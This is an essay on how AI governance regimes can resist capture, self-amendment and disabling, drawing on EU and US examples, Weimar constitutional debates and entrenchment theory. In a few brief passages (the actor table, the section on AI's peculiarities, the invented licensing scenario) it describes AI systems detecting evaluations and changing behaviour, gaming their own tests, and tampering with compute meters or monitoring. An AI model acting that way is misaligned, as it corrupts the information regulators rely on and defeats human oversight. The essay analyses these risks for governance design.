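# How AI governance regimes can protect themselves against capture, amendment and disabling

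## What does it mean for an AI governance regime to protect itself?

An AI governance regime is a set of rules for artificial intelligence together with the bodies that make, apply and enforce them. The European Union's AI Act is part of one such regime, along with the Parliament and Council that passed it, the EU's AI Office and the national authorities that supervise particular uses. By this definition, a single company also has a regime if it writes a safety policy, appoints an officer to apply it and leaves changes to its board. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that this isn't governance, because governance, like refereeing, licensing and auditing, needs a judge who is separate from the party being judged.

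An AI governance regime protects itself through features designed to keep it in force and working. Rules can fail even when nobody breaks them. A legislature can postpone a law the week before it takes effect, an inspectorate can lose its inspectors, and the officials who interpret a standard can gradually come to see it as the companies do. Protective features include a fixed term of office for a regulator, a rule that amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and a duty to publish test results that a minister might prefer to hide.

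### Capture, self-amendment and disabling

Capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it runs against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad laws that legislators passed through their own confusion, as well as good laws that companies lobbied for. Captured rules can be strict. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because these keep newcomers out.

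The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of broadly capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act, may be a case of capture. Companies took part in the drafting, and according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), each stage diluted the text until its protections for human rights were optional. Such dilution could result from capture, but also from officials hearing the companies' objections and finding some of them sound.

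Self-amendment is the use of a regime's own amendment procedure to change the regime, including the procedure itself. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously endanger people's health, safety or rights, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July, the Parliament and Council followed the required lawmaking procedure to adopt the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

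Companies amend their own regimes too, and more easily. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI developer Anthropic promised in the first version of its safety policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who likened the old approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, however, Odysseus relies on other people to restrain him, having his crew bind him so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens.

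Disabling means stopping a regime from working while its text stays in force, for example by removing its staff, money, information or technical controls. The small US government centre that assesses new AI models shows what this can look like. It still exists and has its task, but by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the post within days of being hired, and the next had resigned after a few months. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the centre's findings would be softened to suit the industry; others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and perhaps money.

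Neglect could explain part of this. An office that lacks resources cannot test a model, whether or not anyone meant to disable it. An obvious defence is to give the office a firmer legal footing. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to do so, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, so a president who wanted to abolish it would need Congress to agree.

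Capture, amendment and disabling often overlap, as when a captured legislature amends a regime or a captured official disables it. Capture concerns whose interests a decision serves, while amendment and disabling are things people do to a regime, for good or bad reasons.

### Who can reach what

A working regime depends on its text, people, money, information and, increasingly, technical controls, meaning hardware or software that limits or records what an AI system or data centre does. Regulated companies, governments, the regime's own officials and AI systems can each damage some of these five more easily than others.

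| | Text | People | Money | Information | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Lobby over it; help write codes and standards | Hire officials away; supply new ones | Fund campaigns, research and auditors | Hold most of it and choose what to share | Build and operate them |
| Governments | Pass, amend and repeal it | Appoint and dismiss | Set the budget | Order publication or secrecy | Require them, or lift the requirement |
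| The regime's own officials | Write guidance; grant exemptions | Assign and move staff | Spend it, or decline to ask for it | Decide what to inspect and record | Set and check them |
| AI systems | Draft or summarise it, where officials use them for that | Advise and persuade | Little direct reach | Behave differently under test | Interfere with monitoring they can access |

Governments have the longest reach, but a government is rarely one actor. The executive branch ran the American testing centre, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

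The row for officials is there because officials can undermine their own agency, which people seldom expect. The best-documented case comes from outside AI, at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. In 2017 President Trump put Mick Mulvaney in charge of the bureau, which Mulvaney had once sponsored a bill to abolish. The law article *Administrative Sabotage* describes what he did there while the statute stayed unchanged. He requested no money for the bureau, rescinded or delayed major rules on payday lending and other matters, and lent the bureau's support to a lawsuit against its own constitutional structure.

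What AI systems can do today falls mostly in the last two columns. Some recent models detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Where a test result decides whether a company may release a model, this makes the information behind that decision unreliable.

### Telling a change of mind from subversion

Voters are entitled to change their minds about AI, and legislators are entitled to change the law in response. A regime that treated every amendment as an attack would be defending itself against the public. A regime that protects itself therefore needs a way to distinguish lawful revision from subversion, and legal scholars have drawn that distinction in two ways.

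*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) distinguishes repealing a particular rule from attacking an agency's capacity. An administration that repeals a rule must usually do so openly and defend the decision in court, and its successor can reverse it. Attacks on capacity include leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, piling on busywork and damaging the agency's reputation. They happen largely out of view, courts offer little remedy, and the next administration must spend its time rebuilding. The paper does not object to ordinary changes in policy and enforcement priorities.

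*Administrative Sabotage* defines sabotage by intent. An agency commits it when it deliberately tries to "kill" a programme, by depriving it of legal force, or to "nullify" it, by leaving it in place without practical effect. Mulvaney's defence was that "elections do have consequences". The article replies that Congress as a whole represents practically the same number of voters as the president, and that a statute, unlike a president's dislike of a programme, has survived long negotiation and veto points. This seems right in principle, but it helps less in court than one would hope, because the tools of sabotage (budgets, postings, reorganisations) are also the tools of ordinary management, officials can easily give a technical reason for using them, and judges are reluctant to probe the motives of another branch of government.

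Both tests work best on disabling. They are less useful for judging a legislative vote, which is public and reversible whatever the motives behind it. The Council, for example, justified the EU's delay by citing legal certainty, more uniform implementation and European competitiveness. The regulation was hardly a simple concession to industry, since it also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and cut the grace period for providers to introduce transparency measures for AI-generated content from six months to three. Yet Birhane and colleagues, writing before the final vote, cited reports that the European Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in operation.

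If both accounts are accurate, whether the vote was capture depends on Wei and colleagues' two conditions, and each is hard to establish. The first requires knowing whether the delay harms the public, but people disagree about what AI rules are for, which is why Wei and colleagues decline to settle which outcomes count. The second requires knowing how the legislators would have voted had no company lobbied them, which nobody can observe. The same doubt applies to California's 2025 AI safety law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry, but contested bills also ordinarily become law through bargaining.

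A regime can only protect itself by making some kinds of change slower, more public or more demanding. This burdens honest reformers as well, because no one can reliably tell good amendments from captured ones at the time of the vote.

Durability is also no evidence that the rules are good. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, was duly enacted law. *Administrative Sabotage* concedes that a president would have been justified in undermining it from within, even though this would have been sabotage by the article's definition. Similarly, a two-thirds amendment threshold would protect a licensing rule that large firms obtained to shut out rivals as much as it would protect a wise one.

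### An invented licensing authority

Suppose a parliament creates an AI Licensing Authority with five commissioners. A company needs the Authority's licence to begin a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size. Three votes decide an application, and three commissioners must be present for any vote. The minister for technology appoints the commissioners and can change the size threshold by order. Parliament sets the budget every year and can amend the founding statute by a simple majority. Applicants run their own safety tests, and the Authority's staff review the results. Metering software in each data centre reports how much computation a run uses.

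This is a plausible first draft of a regulator, and it has almost no self-protection. It could fail at any of these points:

- The minister fills three seats with people who came from the licensed companies, or who hope to work for them next. Three is a majority.
- The companies design the safety tests, since nobody else knows how, and the Authority adopts them as its standard.
- Parliament repeals the statute, postpones its starting date or exempts a favoured class of training runs, perhaps those for national defence.
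- The minister raises the threshold until no planned run exceeds it. The licensing duty remains on the books and applies to nobody.
- The minister leaves three seats vacant, so that the Authority can no longer hold a vote. Much then depends on what the statute provides for unanswered applications. If they count as granted after ninety days, the vacancies open the gate. If they count as refused, the industry stops, and the pressure for repeal becomes enormous.
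- Parliament cuts the budget, and the few staff who can read a technical submission leave for jobs at the companies that write them.
- Companies invoke trade secrecy and submit summaries in place of full test results.
- Someone alters the meter so that a large run registers as a small one. That could be an engineer, or an AI system that manages the data centre.
- The staff, short of time, use an AI model to summarise applications, and the model comes from one of the applicants.

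The pressure can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against any central AI regulator partly on the ground that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies stand to lose from AI and would try to sway the regulator. A lawyers' association, for example, might persuade the commissioners to refuse licences for models that give legal advice. This would not be capture in the strict sense, because the Authority does not regulate lawyers, but it would serve the public no better.

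### What is unusual about AI

Regulators of banks, drug makers and power companies have faced problems of this kind for a century. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on work by Thomas Metcalf, identifies three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources. All three are pronounced in the AI industry.

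A handful of very rich companies develop the largest models. This makes the companies easy to find and inspect, but each can also gain a great deal from influencing a single rule, and a group this small can more easily agree on a common position. They might use that position to push for strict rules that keep out newcomers, as in Stigler's account. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology firms have rarely sought such barriers in recent decades, and the 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation.

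AI regulators know less than developers partly because they lack access. Sawaf points out that in financial audit, drug approval and bank supervision, an outside body can directly examine the process it oversees, while AI regulators depend on what developers choose to report. A developer can therefore weaken a regime without lobbying anyone, by disclosing less.

AI develops quickly, so there is a legitimate reason to revise its rules often, and this reason can serve as cover for revisions made in bad faith. The speed also makes delays more damaging. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, and in that time the technology may move well past what the legislators had in mind.

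The last peculiarity has few parallels in older industries. A medicine, for example, does not behave differently because it is in a clinical trial. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six oversight arrangements, from those for the statistical tools that American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. With the sentencing tools, the obstacle to oversight was trade secrecy, which a disclosure order could cure. With the most capable systems, disclosure was no longer enough, because the system might game its own evaluation or have a part in the process meant to govern it. Rost rated all six cases alone, and the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain. It is mildly encouraging that the quality of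 a regime's design seemed to affect its resilience, meaning its ability to lose a part without collapsing, more than it affected its legitimacy. For the invented Authority, that argues for a second, independent source of test results, because even five honest commissioners with a full budget would license a dangerous model if the model could recognise their only test.

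## May a neutral legal order defend its own existence?

Anyone who makes a rule hard to repeal limits the people who may later want to repeal it. Legal theorists debated the largest version of this problem in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933. The constitution let parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote and listed no exceptions. By 1932 the Nazis and the Communists both wanted to replace it, and Hitler had said he would do so by legal means. The theorists disagreed about whether a democracy could stop such parties and still be a democracy.

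### The equal-chance argument

The conservative jurist Carl Schmitt addressed this problem in *Legality and Legitimacy*, which he finished in July 1932. He began with a state in which people obey laws rather than persons, and a law is whatever parliament has enacted by the correct procedure. Such a state takes no view of what its laws should contain, but it still owes the losing side some reason to obey. If 51 voters out of 100 want one thing, the other 49 must live with it. *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on “Legality” and “Legitimacy”* (Adair-Toteff, 2022) explains that, in Schmitt's view, arithmetic alone gives the 51 no right to rule.

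The losers of a vote have reason to accept the result when a people agrees on fundamentals, because they still share most of what the winners want, but they lack that reason when the people is deeply divided. Schmitt thought that requiring a supermajority would not help, because in a divided society it merely leaves a smaller group to oppress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*.

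Even in a divided society, majority rule retains one justification, which is that the losing 49 percent can accept defeat if they have an equal chance of becoming the majority later. Schmitt treated this equal chance as the one principle of justice that a neutral order cannot give up, because without it majority rule is just one group's rule over another.

A legal order that is neutral about everything must also be neutral about its own survival. Suppose a party intends to stop others from competing once it is in power. The order cannot then guarantee every party an equal chance. If it lets this party compete, the party may win lawfully and then lawfully abolish everyone else's chance. If it excludes the party, it denies that party an equal chance, and the party's rivals in office make that decision.

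Schmitt added that the chances are never quite equal. Those in office interpret vague terms such as "public order" and "emergency". When the law is unclear, their orders are presumed valid and take effect at once, while the people harmed wait for a ruling. For example, Vinx recounts in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that before the April 1932 election in Prussia, the largest German state, the governing parties changed the rules so that a new government needed an absolute majority of votes in the state parliament. They then lost their own majority. Nobody else could assemble one, so the old government stayed on as a caretaker. It was using the advantages of office to keep out a rival, the Nazis.

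Schmitt avoided the problem by denying that the constitution was neutral. According to Croce (2024), in *Democracy*, by 1932 he saw two constitutions inside one document. One part let a large enough majority change anything, while the other guaranteed particular rights and institutions. Schmitt wanted the second to prevail. On this reading, some principles could not be amended, and parties that sought to destroy them had no right to an equal chance. Schmitt said that the state should ban both the Nazi and the Communist parties. His reading had little support in the text, which, as Vinx points out, mentions no such limits on amendment.

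### Schmitt after 1933

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933. He defended Hitler's killings of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, until rivals pushed him out of power in 1936. In keeping with his earlier argument that nobody could lawfully amend a constitution out of existence, he described the Nazi takeover as a true revolution, in which the German people had used their constituent power, the power to make a constitution.

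Scholars still disagree about whether Schmitt's 1932 argument can be separated from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one group who think it can, noting that he used it to oppose a Nazi seizure of power by legal means. Others see continuity, because Schmitt's idea of democracy required a people united by a shared identity and shared enemies, and allowed a dictator to create that unity by suppressing whoever did not fit. By that standard, Hitler's rule looks legitimate. *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on whether Schmitt deserves his large present-day readership. In one of them, Ewa Atanassow calls him both a diagnostician and an ideological catalyst of constitutional crises.

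The dilemma does seem separable from Schmitt's politics. It arises whenever there is a procedure for changing governments and a contestant who would abolish it, and people with politics opposed to Schmitt's have taken it seriously. His remedy is harder to defend, because it depends on the claim that only a homogeneous people can live under majority rule. Otto Kirchheimer, a socialist who had written his doctorate under Schmitt, attacked that claim in 1933. Adair–Toteff reports his reply that majority decision secures the greatest measure of freedom precisely where people differ, and that many democracies had coped with crises, including Germany's between 1925 and 1929. Kirchheimer also asked who would oversee those charged with protecting the legal order.

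### Kelsen and the choice of a guardian

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen accepted the conclusion that Schmitt thought unbearable. In a 1932 essay, he argued that a democracy that tries to hold out against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism* (Tinnevelt, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning. Nobody has access to absolute moral values, so every citizen's political opinion must count equally and no authority may rank them. Kelsen concluded that democrats must stay faithful to democracy even while it is being destroyed, with only the hope that the ideal of freedom will revive.

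Kelsen was less resigned than this sounds. A chapter in *Hans Kelsen on Constitutional Democracy*, edited by Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), explains that he expected democratic procedure to change the people who take part in it. A party that has to bargain, and sometimes lose, rarely keeps its doctrine pure, and those who exclude it in advance assume that its members' beliefs will never change. The chapter's example is the Italian Communist Party, which moved from revolution to parliamentary politics after the Second World War. The example is fair, but the Italian communists had decades to moderate and never governed alone. Relying on moderation is much riskier with a party that could end democratic competition after a single victory.

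Gustav Radbruch, another German jurist, started from the same relativism but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if no opinion is absolutely right, the state can tolerate any opinion except one that claims to be absolute, and a majority has no right to abolish democracy permanently.

Kelsen did want a strong defence against people who break the constitution. He had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution, which gave a special court the power to strike down legislation, and he served on that court for most of the decade. He argued for such courts by describing law as a hierarchy, in which a judge applies a statute with some discretion and a legislator applies the constitution with more. Since everyone agrees that somebody should review the judge's decision, he saw no good reason to exempt the legislator's. Without review, Kelsen thought, the constitution would be second-rate law.

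Schmitt replied that constitutional provisions are too vague for judges to apply without making political choices in the name of law. Asking them to do so would politicise the courts without making the constitution less political. He thought parliament could not guard the constitution either, because its parties pursued sectional interests. He wanted the guardian to be the president, who had emergency powers under Article 48 of the constitution.

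A case soon tested both positions. On 20 July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to depose Prussia's caretaker government. He cited street violence, which his own government had helped cause by lifting the ban on the Nazis' paramilitary force. Prussia went to court, where Schmitt appeared for the federal government. In October the judges held that von Papen could not permanently remove the Prussian ministers, but they let him keep temporary control of the state's administration. Kelsen blamed this confused result on the judges' deference to the president, and thought a proper constitutional court could have avoided it. In January 1933 the president made Hitler chancellor, and Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia.

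This record is worse for Schmitt's guardian, the president, than for Kelsen's, a constitutional court, because the president signed the decree against Prussia and appointed Hitler. The republic fell through force as well as neutral procedure. The law that allowed Hitler to legislate without parliament received two-thirds of the votes in March 1933, but the police had arrested many Communist deputies and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. Still, a stronger court might also have failed, because the Weimar constitution relied on the president to carry out its judgments.

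Most later democracies that chose between a court and a president as guardian of the constitution chose a court, though perhaps not quite the kind Kelsen intended. In *The Schmitelsen Court*, Bassok argues that a new kind of constitutional court holds the office Kelsen designed but has the mission and source of legitimacy that Schmitt claimed for the president. Kelsen had expected judges to draw their authority from legal expertise.

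### Three ways of refusing the dilemma

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, coined the term "militant democracy" in two 1937 articles for the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who use its freedoms to abolish it. He shared Schmitt's diagnosis and blamed an exaggerated formalism that kept democracies from excluding parties that rejected democratic rules. He proposed treating the situation as an emergency. Fascism had declared war on democracy, he argued, so democratic governments were under siege and, like any government under siege, could concentrate their powers and suspend fundamental rights. The measures he had in mind included bans on subversive parties and their private armies.

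Croce observes that Loewenstein wrote little about the values that would justify these measures. He mostly wanted to protect a set of institutions run by a liberal-minded elite. His answer is therefore quick to apply but has no obvious stopping point, because the government that benefits from a state of siege also decides when it ends. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* describes elitism as a long-standing charge against the doctrine, which critics have renewed now that theorists have revived it against right-wing populists.

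In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a society that tolerates even the intolerant without limit will end up with no tolerance, which he called the paradox of tolerance. He claimed a right to suppress intolerant views, by force if necessary, once their followers refuse to argue and answer with fists or pistols. He thought suppression unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep such views in check, although people often quote the note as a licence to silence them. He also addressed the puzzle of a majority that votes for a tyrant. Popper defined democracy as institutions through which people can remove their rulers without bloodshed, so a democrat may accept a majority's decision and still fight to keep those institutions.

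In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished whether an intolerant group may complain about being restricted from whether the tolerant may restrict it, two questions that the others had treated as one. He said the group may not complain, because people can only complain about violations of principles they themselves accept. But he thought this did not usually justify restricting the group. The tolerant may limit its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. Otherwise, Rawls argued, they should trust a just constitution to win the group over in time, which is close to what Kelsen hoped.

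Rawls's threshold is high, and his later work made it no easier to apply. Medina (2010) finds a tension in *Political Liberalism*, where Rawls protects even the advocacy of subversion and would restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis, yet allows limits on speech that is intended and likely to incite imminent violence. A democracy that waits for a constitutional crisis before restricting political speech may act too late.

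Loewenstein, Popper and Rawls all reject Schmitt's assumption that a legal order must either be neutral about everything or rest on a homogeneous people. Loewenstein argues that the danger to the order justifies departing from neutrality. Popper lets people hold any opinion but restricts what they do. Rawls keeps equal liberty as the rule and asks for evidence before anyone makes an exception.

### The tests in German law

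West Germany wrote militant democracy into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 9(2) prohibits associations that oppose the constitutional order. Under Article 18, people forfeit freedoms such as speech, press and assembly if they abuse them to fight the "free democratic basic order". Article 21(2) declares unconstitutional any party that seeks, by its aims or its supporters' behaviour, to undermine or abolish that order. Interior ministers may ban an association, subject to review in the courts, but only the Federal Constitutional Court may ban a party or declare a forfeiture of rights. The drafters thus adopted an idea about limits close to Schmitt's, but gave the decision to a constitutional court, the guardian Kelsen had favoured.

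The court has banned two parties, including the Socialist Reich Party, which was modelled on the Nazi party, in 1952. To ban it, the court had to define the order it was protecting, which included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, and equal chances for all political parties with a right to form an opposition. Schmitt had presented the equal chance as something a neutral state owes every competing party. The judges made it part of what the state defends, so a party that works to abolish it forfeits its own claim to an equal chance.

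The 1956 ruling that banned the Communist Party added a test of attitude. The court held that a party may reject the constitution's highest principles but must not take an actively combative, aggressive stance against them. The party's prospect of success did not matter, and the Communists had won 2.2% of the vote in the previous federal election.

In 2017 the court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), although it found that the party aimed to abolish the free democratic basic order and was working towards it. Under the court's new test, a ban required concrete and weighty evidence that success was at least possible, and the NPD had no seats in any state parliament. The court also reduced the protected order to three essentials: human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The 1956 ban might well have failed under this test.

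Parliament responded to the judgment by adding a milder sanction to Article 21, the loss of public funding, which can be imposed even on a party with no prospect of achieving its aims. In January 2024 the court applied it for the first time, cutting off funding to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. The government has asked the court to declare a forfeiture of rights under Article 18 only a handful of times, always without success. Ministers have more freedom to act under Article 9(2), and they can overreach. In July 2024 the interior minister used the law on associations to ban the publisher of a far-right magazine, *Compact*, and in June 2025 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban.

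The harder case is Alternative for Germany (AfD), which won about a fifth of the vote in February 2025. That May the domestic intelligence service classified it as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. The AfD sued, and the service suspended the label while the case went on. A party of that size could plainly meet the test of possible success that the NPD failed, but a ban would take away the party that millions of voters chose. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller has argued that countries able to practise militant democracy probably don't need it, while those that need it can't have it.

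In December 2024 the German parliament also moved basic rules about the Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, including the judges' twelve-year terms and the ban on their re-election, so that an ordinary majority can no longer change them. Tinnevelt calls this approach "militant constitutionalism". Unlike militant democracy, which identifies enemies and tries to keep them from office, it also limits the damage they can do to institutions after they win. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance who the enemies are.

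### Who decides who the enemy is?

The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman see the decision about what counts as a threat to the democratic order as the central flaw of militant democracy. Croce reports their argument that no prior legal norm can settle this question, so whoever has the power to enforce a decision must make it arbitrarily. On this view, Schmitt made explicit the arbitrariness that Loewenstein left implicit, and a measure meant to keep authoritarians out gives those in power an authoritarian tool.

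Kirchheimer's account of Weimar supports the worry. He complained in 1932 that the authorities claimed to treat Nazis and Communists alike but in practice tolerated the Nazis, whose goals seemed to them conservative, and suppressed the Communists. The German court's procedure removes some of this arbitrariness. It hears both sides, publishes its reasons and needs two-thirds of the judges on the panel to ban a party. But the court changed its test between 1956 and 2017 without any relevant change in the text, which shows how much discretion remains. I think most lawyers would say that calling its decisions "arbitrary" is an overstatement, though calling them "political" might not be.

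In a 2018 article, Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman reject both militant democracy and Kelsen's reliance on procedure, and propose a third, social model that draws on the Weimar jurist Hermann Heller. They argue that people turn against democracy when poverty and exclusion leave them with little stake in it, so a democracy defends itself best by reducing inequality and widening participation. This approach avoids naming enemies, but it works slowly and offers little to a government that faces a hostile party at the next election.

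Defenders of militant democracy have tried to answer the objection by narrowing what they defend. Alexander Kirshner argues in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) that antidemocrats keep their right to take part in politics, and that others may restrict them only to stop them from violating the same right in other people. He holds that even a justified restriction involves a democratic wrong, which the state should keep small and later repair.

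Bastiaan Rijpkema's *Militant Democracy* (2018) builds on a 1936 lecture by the Dutch jurist George van den Bergh. On this view, democracy is distinguished by self-correction, since voters can reverse any decision they come to regret. A decision to abolish democracy is the exception, because it removes the means of reversing it. The state may therefore ban a party that would end regular elections, political competition or free expression, but must tolerate every other party, however unpleasant its programme. Judges still have to exercise judgement, but on a much narrower question than whether a party is an enemy.

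Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, would protect more. The European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR) describes his theory as taking its content from Rawls and its militant form from Schmitt. He treats basic liberal rights as a precondition of legitimate government, so the state may act early to keep a majority from voting them away. Stating in advance what is protected answers the charge of arbitrariness. But a longer list of protections lets a court treat more ordinary political disagreements as attacks on the constitution.

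### From constitutions to AI regulators

An AI regulator's opponents are often companies, and the most troubling objection to militant measures does not apply to them. Kelsen and Kirshner worry about citizens losing their say in politics. Companies have no vote, and a statute that keeps AI developers off the board that licenses them does not take away anyone's vote.

However, the law often protects what companies say. In the United States, the First Amendment covers petitions to the government, and since *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court has protected independent political spending by corporations. A law against lobbying for the repeal of an AI statute would almost certainly be unconstitutional there. It would also be a bad law, since companies know things about their systems that legislators need to hear. Rules that require lobbyists to disclose their meetings and payments restrict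 speech far less.

The other difference is that a regulator is not the constitution. If parliament abolishes an AI regulator by an ordinary vote, the next parliament can bring it back. Voters keep their liberties, so Rawls's condition for restricting opponents is not met, and self-correction in Rijpkema's sense continues. Neither theory justifies preventing a majority from changing a particular licensing threshold. Rijpkema's does suggest a reason to give extra protection to incident reports, test results and powers of inspection, because a later majority can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about. If a company could use its AI systems to take lasting control of elections or the government, that would threaten the constitutional order itself, and the arguments for militant democracy would apply more or less directly.

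The problem of naming enemies is almost the same in AI governance. Suppose the statute of the invented AI Licensing Authority disqualified any commissioner "opposed to the purposes of the Act". A minister could use the clause against an industry lobbyist, but also against an academic who thinks the Authority burdens harmless research, or one who repeatedly criticises it as far too lax. A clause that disqualified anyone a licence-holder had paid in the past three years would require no judgement about beliefs. Because it follows Popper's preference for judging conduct, however, it would miss a commissioner who favours the companies out of sincere conviction.

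Kelsen's position is more useful here than the image of the sinking ship suggests. If the minister paralyses the Authority by leaving seats empty, a court can order the minister to fill them, provided the statute imposes a clear duty to do so. The order would defend the Act against an official who is disabling it, and parliament would remain free to repeal the Act.

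## Can a law prevent its own repeal?

A parliament that wants an AI statute to last could include a clause that forbids its repeal or requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it. This is called entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) use the example of a law against bicycles in a park to show how entrenchment can fail.

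Suppose a law bans bicycles, and a second clause requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. If 51% of a later parliament want to allow bicycles, they cannot repeal the ban directly, but they can first repeal the second clause, which is an ordinary provision, and then the ban. A third clause protecting the second would not stop them, because they could repeal the third clause first. A self-entrenching clause would stop them, because it requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the clause itself.

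Drafters often leave the two-step route open. The US Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. But as the philosopher Peter Suber points out in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, no provision protects that sentence. Congress and three-quarters of the states could perhaps repeal it by an ordinary amendment, and then cut Wyoming to one senator over its objection. A court might block this by holding that the sentence implicitly protects itself, since it would otherwise be of little use.

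In 2019, the British government got around a supermajority requirement that was not itself protected from ordinary legislation. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 let the House of Commons call an early election by a two-thirds vote. When Boris Johnson's government could not reach two-thirds, it introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill needed only a simple majority, and the election took place that December.

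### Can a rule govern its own replacement?

Self-entrenchment assumes that a legal rule can apply to itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this leads to a contradiction when lawmakers use a rule to replace that same rule. Suber wrote a book about the problem, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, and one of its chapters, *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's argument. Suppose a constitution permits amendments only by a two-thirds vote of parliament, and parliament uses that procedure to adopt a new amendment clause, which permits amendments only by referendum. The new clause seems to become law as follows:

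1. A proposed amendment becomes law if, and only if, two-thirds of parliament approve it.
2. Two-thirds of parliament approved the new clause.
3. The new clause is therefore law, so a proposed amendment becomes law if, and only if, voters approve it in a referendum.

Step 3 contradicts step 1. An argument is invalid if its conclusion contradicts its premises and the premises are consistent with each other. Ross believed that a change in the law is valid only if it follows logically from existing law, so he concluded that the new clause could not get its validity from the old one.

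The argument is still flawed, because the new clause depends on the old one as a premise and also contradicts it. The two clauses are never in force at the same time, but that only spares the courts from having to apply conflicting laws.

Ross knew that countries do change their amendment clauses, so he looked for another source of validity. He proposed an unwritten higher rule, under which people must obey the authority set up by the amendment clause until that authority appoints a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Parliament can then replace the amendment clause without using the clause to contradict itself, but nobody can change the higher rule. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, another chapter of the book, Suber objects that needing such a rule is no evidence that it exists.

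The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Ross's starting point. He argued that enacting a law is something people do, not a deduction. In his account, the most basic rules of a legal system are law because its officials accept and apply them. An amendment clause prescribes a procedure that applies until someone uses it to replace it with another.

Suber agrees with Hart about what makes something law and with Ross about the logic. He thinks the contradiction is real and that legal systems function despite it. According to *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990), Suber's summary of the book, 47 of the 50 American states have used their constitutions' amendment clauses to change those same clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes on logical grounds. Suber adds that if every law had to follow from an earlier law, no legal system could have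 started.

This evidence is convincing about ordinary changes to amendment clauses, but less so about permanent ones. Suber concludes that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability, so a clause that permanently forbids its own repeal will fail. But he concedes that the states' history does not show whether an amendment clause could irrevocably limit itself.

Suber also designed a game, *Nomic*, in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. It starts with 29 rules, 16 of them labelled "immutable". To change one of these, a player must first get a unanimous vote to relabel it "mutable", and can then propose an amendment in the usual way. The unanimity rule is itself "immutable", so players can't use the usual procedure to remove it and then amend the rules it protects. With unanimous agreement, however, they can eventually change any rule, and may even repeal the rule that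 they must obey the rules. When a German philosopher objected to this, Suber defended it by saying that players who repeal that rule deserve the consequences.

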